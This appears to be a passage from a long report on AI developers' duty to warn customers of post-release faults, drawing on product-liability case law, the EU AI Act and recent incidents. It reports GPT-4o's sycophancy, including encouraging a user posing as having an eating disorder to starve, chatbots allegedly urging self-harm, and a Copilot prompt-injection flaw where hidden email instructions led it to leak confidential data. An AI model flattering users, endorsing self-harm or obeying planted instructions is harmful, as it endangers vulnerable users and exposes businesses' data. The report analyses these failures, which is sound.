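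Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from software that prepares programs for Google's chips and sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. Anthropic had found a related problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault.

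Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day.

### Falls in quality after an update

Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026, this time because of changes to Claude Code itself. On 4 March it reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning to shorten delays, and explained this in a message inside the product. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained.

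On 26 March Anthropic released an update meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion happen again at every later step, so the model lost the record of why it had made earlier changes to a program. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and their usage allowances seemed to run out faster. Anthropic's reviewers and automatic tests missed the bug, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions that staff ran. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

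On 16 April Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. The company had found no harm in weeks of testing, but wider tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one measure, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic explained all three problems on 23 April and reset every subscriber's usage limits. According to Nolan, the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later pointed out that it had listed its deliberate changes in a public update log. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open, saying it had documented the causes in full. But customers cannot learn about a bug that nobody has yet found from a log of deliberate changes.

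Anthropic fixed the deletion bug on 10 April, so it must have understood the bug by then, but it did not explain it to users for another 13 days. The fix did not correct the programs people had written with the tool since 26 March, so those people had a reason to check their work. A warning might not have reached all of them, though, since most users had left the reasoning setting on medium even after Anthropic repeatedly showed them how to restore the higher one.

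### Harmful tendencies

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, too flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

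Besides giving annoying compliments, ChatGPT supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement to go hungry, and ChatGPT gave it.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release and later called that decision "the wrong call".

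Customers' reports are a poor safeguard against this kind of failure, because someone who enjoys being told that a bad idea is brilliant is more likely to praise the answer than to complain. In this case, enough people did complain that OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the release. It began withdrawing the update the next day and has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

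### Security weaknesses

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could follow those instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker, even if the employee had not clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June, saying it knew of no attack on a customer.

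An earlier announcement might have helped attackers, but for several months Microsoft knew something its customers would have wanted to consider when deciding which files Copilot could read.

Other weaknesses appear in the code the model writes. The security company Veracode found that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of the programming tasks it tested. Nolan reports this alongside the complaints about Claude Code, but the weakness predates them, since two older Claude models had scored 50 and 51 per cent. OpenAI's models introduced vulnerabilities in about 30 per cent of tasks. A customer using only Claude could not easily have discovered this difference.

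### How long customers waited

The number of people affected is often the hardest fact to find. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, but OpenAI did not publish how many received a harmful answer.

| Failure | When it began | When the developer knew | When customers heard | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three faults in Anthropic's servers | 5 August 2025, with two more in late August | Investigation opened in late August; fixes from 2 September | Full explanation in mid-September | Up to 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour of the routing fault |
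| Three changes to Claude Code | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Reports under investigation from early March; deletion bug understood by 10 April | Lower reasoning setting announced at once; full explanation on 23 April | No figure published |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | The chief executive acknowledged it on X on 27 April; website statement on 29 April | No figure published |
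| ChatGPT errors | 25 November 2026, 11:49 UTC or earlier | By 11:49 UTC | 11:49 UTC | Some users across subscription plans |
| Copilot email weakness | Unknown | January 2025 | June 2025 | No known attacks |

### What developers publish after release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they tell the public. The latest edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 questions each. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

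The fall partly reflects a harder test, because Wan and colleagues kept only 9 questions unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. But some companies also stopped publishing things they had disclosed before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented reports of AI incidents were rising at the same time.

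The companies earned an average of 43 per cent of the available points for monitoring after release. IBM earned all of them, OpenAI 71 per cent, Anthropic 57 per cent and Google 43 per cent, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. The average was 25 per cent for information about how people use the models, and 29 per cent for information about who uses them and in which products.

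The monitoring score covers seven questions, including whether the company discloses major security incidents, rewards people who report flaws and summarises the feedback it receives. None is about telling customers when quality falls, so a company could get a perfect score without doing so. The closest question, in another part of the index, is whether the company publishes a log of changes to its model. All 13 companies do, but six, including Amazon and Meta, do not explain how they number and retire versions of their models, which makes it harder for a business to know which version it is using.

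The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. That would give developers a commercial reason to be open with large customers, but it cannot fully explain the scores, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored 39.

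## When must a manufacturer warn buyers after the sale?

A manufacturer must often warn buyers if it discovers, after the sale, that its product could injure them or damage their property. This post-sale duty to warn can begin after the customer has paid, so it avoids the timing problem that defeats many contract and consumer claims about software. But it seldom protects a customer who loses only money, and American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

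### Comstock v General Motors

Robert Comstock was a mechanic at a Buick dealership in Michigan. On 18 January 1954 a customer, Leon Friend, brought in a 1953 Buick whose power brakes had failed the day before. The assistant service manager, Clifford Wentworth, knew about the brakes but forgot a few minutes later and got in to move the car. It crushed Comstock's right leg, which he eventually lost.

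Buick, a division of General Motors, already knew about the fault. Within weeks of the model's launch in autumn 1952, brakes had begun to fail suddenly because a sealing ring let brake fluid escape. In November 1953 Buick sent its dealers a technical bulletin about the loss of fluid. It made nearly 8,000 repair kits available that quarter and produced another 44,000 in the next. Dealers were to fix any affected car that came in, at General Motors' expense, even if the owner had not complained.

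Nobody told the owners. Wentworth testified that Buick's service department had not let him write to them and that it was "a hush thing". Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was the dealers' job. He also said that Buick did not know who all the owners were, and admitted that it had done nothing to find out.

The trial judge ended the claim against General Motors because he thought Wentworth's carelessness had broken the link between the defect and the injury. The Supreme Court of Michigan ordered a new trial. Justice Edwards (1959), in *Comstock v. General Motors Corp*, accepted that a jury might find that Buick had made and tested the brakes with reasonable care. Even so, once Buick learned of a hidden defect that endangered life, it had to take "all reasonable means to convey effective warning" to the people who had bought the cars. General Motors argued that a warning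 would have changed nothing, since Friend knew his brakes were faulty as soon as they failed. Edwards replied that Friend looked after his car and, if warned, would probably have had the brakes repaired before they failed.

Buick's approach looks a lot like a silent software fix. An AI developer that corrects a fault on its own servers improves on Buick by reaching every customer at once. But the repair does not correct the work that customers did before it, as with the deletion bug in Claude Code.

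### The four conditions of section 10

The modern American version of the rule is in section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. The Institute approved this one in May 1997, and Henderson, Patterson and colleagues (1997), in *Restatement Third, Torts*, reproduce the text of its rules. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if four conditions hold:

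1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people who need a warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate a warning effectively, and those who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

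Suppose a developer supplies 400 medical clinics with a model for summarising patients' records. In March, the developer's engineers find that a February update made the model leave out some drug allergies.

The developer clearly knows of a substantial risk to people, so the first condition holds. It would not hold if the same model, with the same fault, summarised news articles. The condition also covers what the developer should have known, so a company that ignored a run of complaints could not use its ignorance as a defence. It is harder to say how many complaints are enough. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes an appeal by a man who crashed when the front forks of his electric bicycle buckled on a speed bump. Earlier buyers had told the seller about damaged forks, but the trial judge thought their complaints pointed to rough shipping and dismissed the case. The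 appeal court held that the judge had misapplied a statute, which did not limit the seller's duty to take reasonable care after the bicycle had left its control.

The second condition is much easier for an AI developer to meet than it was for Buick. The developer has an account and an email address for every clinic, and a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell that an allergy is missing. The condition would be harder to meet if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, or if the clinics had bought it inside another company's software. The developer could not reach the patients itself, but it could ask the clinics to warn them.

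Clinics can act on a warning by going back to the original records, which satisfies the third condition. A warning about flattery is less likely to work, because a user may not believe a notice that the chatbot is too agreeable if it has already persuaded him that his delusions are true.

To weigh the risk against the burden of warning, suppose the clinics produce 50,000 summaries a week and one in 5,000 omits a serious allergy. That is ten dangerous summaries a week, while emailing 400 clinics takes little effort. The larger burdens are the developer's embarrassment, any customers it loses and the hours clinics spend checking. If the developer sent a similar email about every minor fault, clinics would soon stop reading its emails, so the fourth condition also makes important warnings less likely to be ignored.

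Manufacturers of physical goods have long disliked this duty. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Restatement, called it "timeless" and a "monster duty". A company may have to trace machines it sold decades ago that have since changed hands several times. This objection is weaker for a hosted AI model, since the developer deals with its customers every day and can put a notice on their screens.

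### How the states differ

Some states have accepted section 10 or something close to it. LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* explains that the Iowa Supreme Court adopted the test and held that judges must give the jury the specific factors, rather than only asking whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* notes that New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that a manufacturer discovers, or reasonably should discover, after the product leaves its control.

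Other states are more cautious. In *DeSantis v Frick* (1999), the claimant argued that the maker of a refrigeration system sold in 1964 should have told the owner about a safety component it began recommending after the sale. The Pennsylvania court refused to adopt section 10, under which a seller may have to warn even if the product had no defect when sold. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), Minnesota's highest court held that the maker of a motor inside a ventilator had no post-sale duty to warn of a possible fire, but it let other claims about the motor continue.

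These differences matter for AI because an update can introduce a fault that was not there when the customer signed up. Section 10 covers such a fault directly. In a state that requires the defect to have existed at the time of sale, the customer would have to argue that the update was itself a new product, or that the developer supplies the model afresh each time someone uses it. The second argument has some force for a hosted model. If a court accepted it, the ordinary duty to warn at the time of sale would cover most of these faults.

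### Warning, repair and recall

A duty to warn does not oblige the manufacturer to repair the product. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily undertakes a recall and does it carelessly. The Michigan Supreme Court, which decided *Comstock*, refused in *Gregory v Cincinnati Inc* (1995) to create a duty to repair or recall. Recalling thousands of machines costs far more than writing to their owners, and courts have preferred to leave the decision on recalls to legislators and regulators.

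With a hosted AI model, fixing a fault is often easier for the developer than telling customers about it. Restoring last month's version may take an afternoon, but the company dreads the announcement. The law therefore requires the step that a developer has more reason to skip. Under section 10 alone, a developer that has clearly warned its customers can also leave the fault in place.

### The same duty in English law

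English judges reached a similar position through the ordinary law of negligence. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), a wheel came off an Austin Allegro on a motorway and a passenger suffered severe injuries. The manufacturer had known for some time that wheels were coming off these cars. Like Buick, it had told its dealers what to do but had not warned the owners. Mr Justice Willis held that it should have made "a clean breast of the problem" and recalled the cars it could reach.

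The second case, *E. Hobbs (Farms) Ltd. v. The Baxenden Chemical Co. Ltd* (1992), concerned insulating foam in farm buildings. The farmer thought the foam would stop burning by itself. A fire that started in a barn spread to other buildings. Sir Michael Ogden, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, held the manufacturer liable and said that its duty of care did not end with the sale. A manufacturer that realises its silence may lead to injury must take reasonable steps to warn past customers.

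Trial judges decided both cases, so a later court could depart from them, and *Walton* never appeared in the main law reports. Still, the two decisions put English law much closer to American law on post-sale warnings than it is in insurance. On recall, *Walton* requires more of a manufacturer than section 11 does. English judges could probably go further on post-sale warnings than in insurance because they could award damages for the injury.

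### Customers who only lose money

The main limit on all these rules is the kind of harm they cover. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* summarises the Restatement's basic premise as liability for harm to persons or property. If a product merely fails to work, or damages only itself, American courts generally limit the buyer to contract claims under the economic loss rule. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where faulty supertanker turbines damaged only themselves but left the charterers with repair costs and lost income.

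An English case, *Hamble Fisheries v Gardner* (1999), is even closer to the AI question because the company knew about the fault and did not warn its customers. A fishing boat's engine broke down because of a defective piston, and the boat's owner argued that the engine company should have warned them. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the breakdown had cost the owner money but had caused no injury or damage to other property.

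This excludes most users of the summarising tool. A patient who is given a drug she is allergic to can argue that the developer should have warned her clinic. A law firm that misses a filing date because the same fault removed the date from a summary has lost only money, and will usually have to rely on its contract. A software company that spends a month repairing code written by a degraded model will usually have to do the same. If a faulty AI agent deletes a customer's files, the outcome is less certain, because courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

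The limit makes sense for a duty that a manufacturer owes to strangers such as Comstock, who had no chance to negotiate with General Motors. A law firm does have a contract with its AI supplier, but if that contract offers no protection either, nobody has to tell the firm about the missing dates.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. This matters because strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, applies only to products.

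The leading AI decision so far is *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that software could not be a product, but on 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* sets out the arguments). Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design, but not where it lay in the ideas and expression in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects the ruling with litigation over social media, where courts had already begun to consider how a platform works and not only whether it is a physical object.

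The line between design and ideas could still exclude many AI failures. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product. A developer would compare a wrong medical answer to a wrong entry in the encyclopaedia. A claimant would reply that the book was the same for every reader and that its publisher had not built a machine to generate the entries. The claimant's argument is stronger when a particular update caused the fault, as with the missing allergies, because she can point to an engineering decision.

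### The claims against Character.AI and OpenAI

Garcia's case settled in January 2026 before a jury could consider it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI announced on 12 October 2026 that it had filed for bankruptcy and would seek a buyer in a court-supervised sale. Such a filing normally suspends private lawsuits against the company, and plaintiffs who win may have to share the sale proceeds with its other creditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) says that Disney opened the bidding at $20 million for a licence to the technology.

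Kentucky's attorney general is also suing Character.AI. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes allegations that in 2025 the company's chatbots told users to starve themselves. The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

OpenAI faces many more cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued it for failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought the Californian suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve at first, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by 1 December.

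Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that product liability law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. The families reply that OpenAI chose to design ChatGPT for emotional closeness at the expense of safety. The dispute was unresolved at the start of December, and claimants have prepared for losing this argument. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, pleads failure to warn as negligence as well as strict liability, and the negligence claim might survive a finding that ChatGPT is a service.

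OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate claim about a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's arguments that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Unlike the warning in *Comstock*, which concerned a fault in the product, this one would concern a single user's intentions.

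On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of saying its products were safe when they were not. These legal claims concern what OpenAI said, and would not by themselves establish a duty to volunteer bad news.

A business with only financial losses has to bring a different kind of claim. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct their own litigation. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* notes that Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a service provider and alleges wrongs such as interference with a contract and practising law without a licence.

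### The EU's new rules

The European Union has avoided the American argument about services by defining software as a product in Directive 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive. The definition includes AI systems and applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it over the internet. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes information as such, for instance the contents of an e-book, so the mushroom problem partly remains.

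The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An older AI model could still be covered, because the preamble treats a substantial modification as a new release, whether it results from an update or from the system's continued learning.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new Directive keeps that defence, but not for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of updates needed for safety if the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control. The developer of the clinics' model therefore could not defend itself by saying that the model recorded allergies correctly until February.

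The Directive is stricter than section 10 in one way, since the injured person does not have to prove that the developer knew about the fault. It is also less direct, because it creates no separate duty to warn. A developer becomes liable when its defective product injures someone, and a prompt warning helps the developer mainly by preventing the injury.

The Directive covers fewer kinds of harm than many business customers would like. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The clinics' patients could sue, but the clinics could not recover their own costs, and the law firm would again have only its contract to rely on.

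Each member state must put these rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its existing product liability statute. The timing matters because under EU law an individual cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and an injured person who still loses may have a claim against the state.

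Britain has left the EU and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. A British patient harmed by a hosted AI model would therefore probably have to rely on negligence. *Hobbs* and *Walton* are the best authorities for arguing that the developer should have given a warning.

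## What must AI developers already tell customers under statutes and contracts?

AI developers must already tell customers about some failures, mostly those involving security or personal data. Most of the recent AI laws instead require reports to governments. The European Union's broadest duty to warn the users of a faulty AI system will not apply until December 2027, and Colorado repealed a similar duty before it took effect. Most customers must therefore rely mainly on their contracts, which usually require developers to give notice of planned changes but include little about known faults.

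### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets heavy obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or judge creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider and a business that uses it a deployer. Article 20 contains the main duty to warn. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

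A fault triggers the duty only if it breaches the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate throughout their lives, so a fall in quality can be a breach. If an update causes a tool that ranks job applications to overlook professional qualifications, and the tool is no longer accurate enough, the provider must tell the employers who use it. A similar loss of accuracy in a tool that summarises news articles would not trigger the duty, because that tool is not high-risk.

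Article 20 sets no separate deadline for telling deployers. It also does not specify whether the provider must explain which past results the fault affected. The employers would need to know this before they could reconsider the applicants they had turned down.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. Systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws have until 2 August 2028. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. The European standards bodies had missed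 deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

The duty may never apply to some systems. Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and never redesigned could remain exempt from Article 20 permanently. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. Developers of hosted models are less likely to keep the exemption because they change their models often, though a small update might not count as a significant change.

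### Businesses that build on someone else's model

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model's developer to give those companies information that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk.

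This duty comes closer than any other now in force to requiring developers to disclose a fall in quality. If a developer learns that its model has begun to leave details out of long summaries, that flaw is surely a limitation. But the developer only has to make the information available, so it could argue that it complied by editing a document that few builders will reopen.

Only customers that build AI systems with a model benefit. The Act covers systems that a business creates for its own use, so a company that uses a model to make a tool for its own staff probably counts as a builder, but a law firm that only subscribes to a chatbot does not.

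A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. Under the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories update their documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model. They must also give a builder any further information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days of a request. The duty to answer requests helps a builder find a fault only if it already suspects one, because otherwise it will not send a request.

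Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules (RiskTemplate, 2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Builders can report a developer through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They must identify themselves, but the Commission handles complaints in confidence. A successful complaint might lead to a fine, but the Act gives the builder no right to compensation.

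The two duties will have to work together. Suppose a software company builds its tool for ranking job applications on another developer's model, and an update to that model causes a fault in the tool. From December 2027 the software company must tell the employers once it has reason to think that the tool breaks the Act. But the model's developer may be the only one who knows about the fault. If the developer merely revises its documentation, the employers will hear nothing until the software company notices. The Act will also require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information it needs, and it would be sensible to include a clause on known faults in that agreement.

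### Security failures

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn users about vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and about severe incidents affecting the product's security, such as those that could let malicious code into a user's network.

The Act's text, reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and to tell them how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't do so in time, the national cybersecurity team that received its official report can warn users instead. Manufacturers therefore have a reason not to delay, since they may lose control of the announcement.

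The deadlines for informing the authorities are much more precise than the deadline for informing users. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later. Manufacturers must tell users after becoming aware of the problem, but there is no set number of hours or days. Addleshaw Goddard points out that a customer's complaint or a news report can make the manufacturer aware. Manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems, but they must report those they learn of, even in products they no longer support.

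The Act also provides that merely notifying the authorities does not increase a manufacturer's liability. This protection refers only to official reports, not to the notice to users, which is the document a customer's lawyer would be most likely to quote.

Many AI products fall outside the Act because they run on the developer's servers. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, as explained in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that they only reach remotely. However, it also covers a manufacturer's remote servers if an installed product needs them to perform one of its functions. A chatbot's phone app could therefore bring the servers behind it within the Act, while a customer using the same chatbot through a web browser would probably have no right to a warning. This distinction makes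 little sense when an attack affects app and browser users equally.

A business that builds AI into its own installed product may also have to report. CMS says it makes little legal difference whether the business pays for access to a commercial model or uses a public one.

Two older EU laws cover some hosted services. The NIS 2 Directive, on the security of important networks, requires cloud companies and others to notify customers, where appropriate, of significant incidents likely to affect the service. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a developer that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer without undue delay if someone steals that data, because the customer may then have only 72 hours to inform its regulator. California requires a company that holds personal data for another business to notify that business immediately after discovering a breach.

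None of these laws would clearly have required Microsoft to warn customers about the Copilot weakness while it was working on a fix, because it knew of no attack. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to publish details of vulnerabilities they have fixed, though they may delay publication if they can justify the delay. That rule would cover a case like Copilot's if the Act applied to the product.

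### Colorado's 90-day rule

In 2024 Colorado passed the American statute that came closest to putting a duty of candour on AI developers. It covered high-risk systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a developer learned from its own testing or from a deployer's credible report that such a system had probably caused unlawful discrimination, it had to tell the state's attorney general and every known deployer without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days.

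Suppose one bank reported on 1 March that a lending tool was rejecting older applicants unfairly. The developer would have had until 30 May to warn every other bank it knew was using the tool, including those that had noticed no problem.

The rule never took effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original law was due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Critics had thought the original obligations would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law drops the developer's general duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments.

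Colorado's new AI law keeps several documentation requirements. According to Mondaq, developers and deployers must record and communicate the kinds of data used in training and the system's constraints. This information mainly helps a customer decide whether and how to use a system, much as Mansfield's rule helped an underwriter decide whether to insure a fort. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

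### Reports to governments

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a general limit of 15 days, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. A provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later, as English hospitals can when they tell a patient about an incident.

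Under the EU AI Act, a customer may not be told that a system it uses has injured someone elsewhere. Suppose a hospital in Lyon finds that a high-risk system has injured a patient. The Act will require the hospital to tell the provider, and the provider to tell the French authorities. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell a hospital in Turin that uses the same system. The provider would have to warn the Turin hospital under Article 20 only if it had reason to think the system did not comply with the Act.

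Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only part of the Act. But that part includes the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see what Article 73 covers before December 2027.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

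California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. Both laws target catastrophes, such as mass deaths or a model escaping its developer's control, so a legal summary that omits dates would fall far below their thresholds. California also exempts the incident reports from its public-records law, so customers cannot obtain them by asking the state. SB 53 does require developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but that report does not have to mention faults found later.

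Three main bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a federal regulator and a system for evaluating powerful models, so the resulting information would probably also go to the government first.

Developers have good reasons to tell a government about some dangers before telling customers. Officials can investigate an attack or order a product off the market, while a public warning might help the attacker. Those reasons are weak when the problem is a bad summary, because the customer is the one who can check the work.

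The table groups the main duties by recipient. Where it gives both an amount and a percentage, the percentage is of worldwide annual turnover, and the limit is generally the higher of the two.

| Duty | Who must hear | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | None set for the notice | €15 million or 3 per cent | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
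| AI Act, Article 53 | Businesses building on the model | Information kept up to date; 14 days to answer requests under the code | €15 million or 3 per cent | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act, notice to users | Affected users, sometimes all users | Timely, after the manufacturer becomes aware | €15 million or 2.5 per cent | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | The customer whose data the developer handles | Without undue delay | €10 million or 2 per cent | In force |
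| Colorado's 2024 Act | Known deployers and the attorney general | 90 days | $20,000 per violation | Repealed before it took effect |
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of infrastructure | Set by each member state | Formally in force, with little to apply to |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3 per cent | In force |
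| Cyber Resilience Act, official reports | National cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | €15 million or 2.5 per cent | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | State government | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Applies from January 2027 |

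### What standard contracts promise

A developer can promise more in its contract than a statute requires. The terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published for business customers in 2025 followed a similar pattern, but developers often revise their standard terms, so a customer has to check the current wording.

The developers promised the most notice for events they planned themselves. Google promised to tell customers about material changes to a service that would materially affect them, if they had signed up for such notices. Its general cloud terms also promised 12 months' notice, with exceptions, before it discontinued a service. Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model, and OpenAI published a schedule of retirement dates. All three companies also promised to tell customers about breaches of personal data, as European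 law requires.

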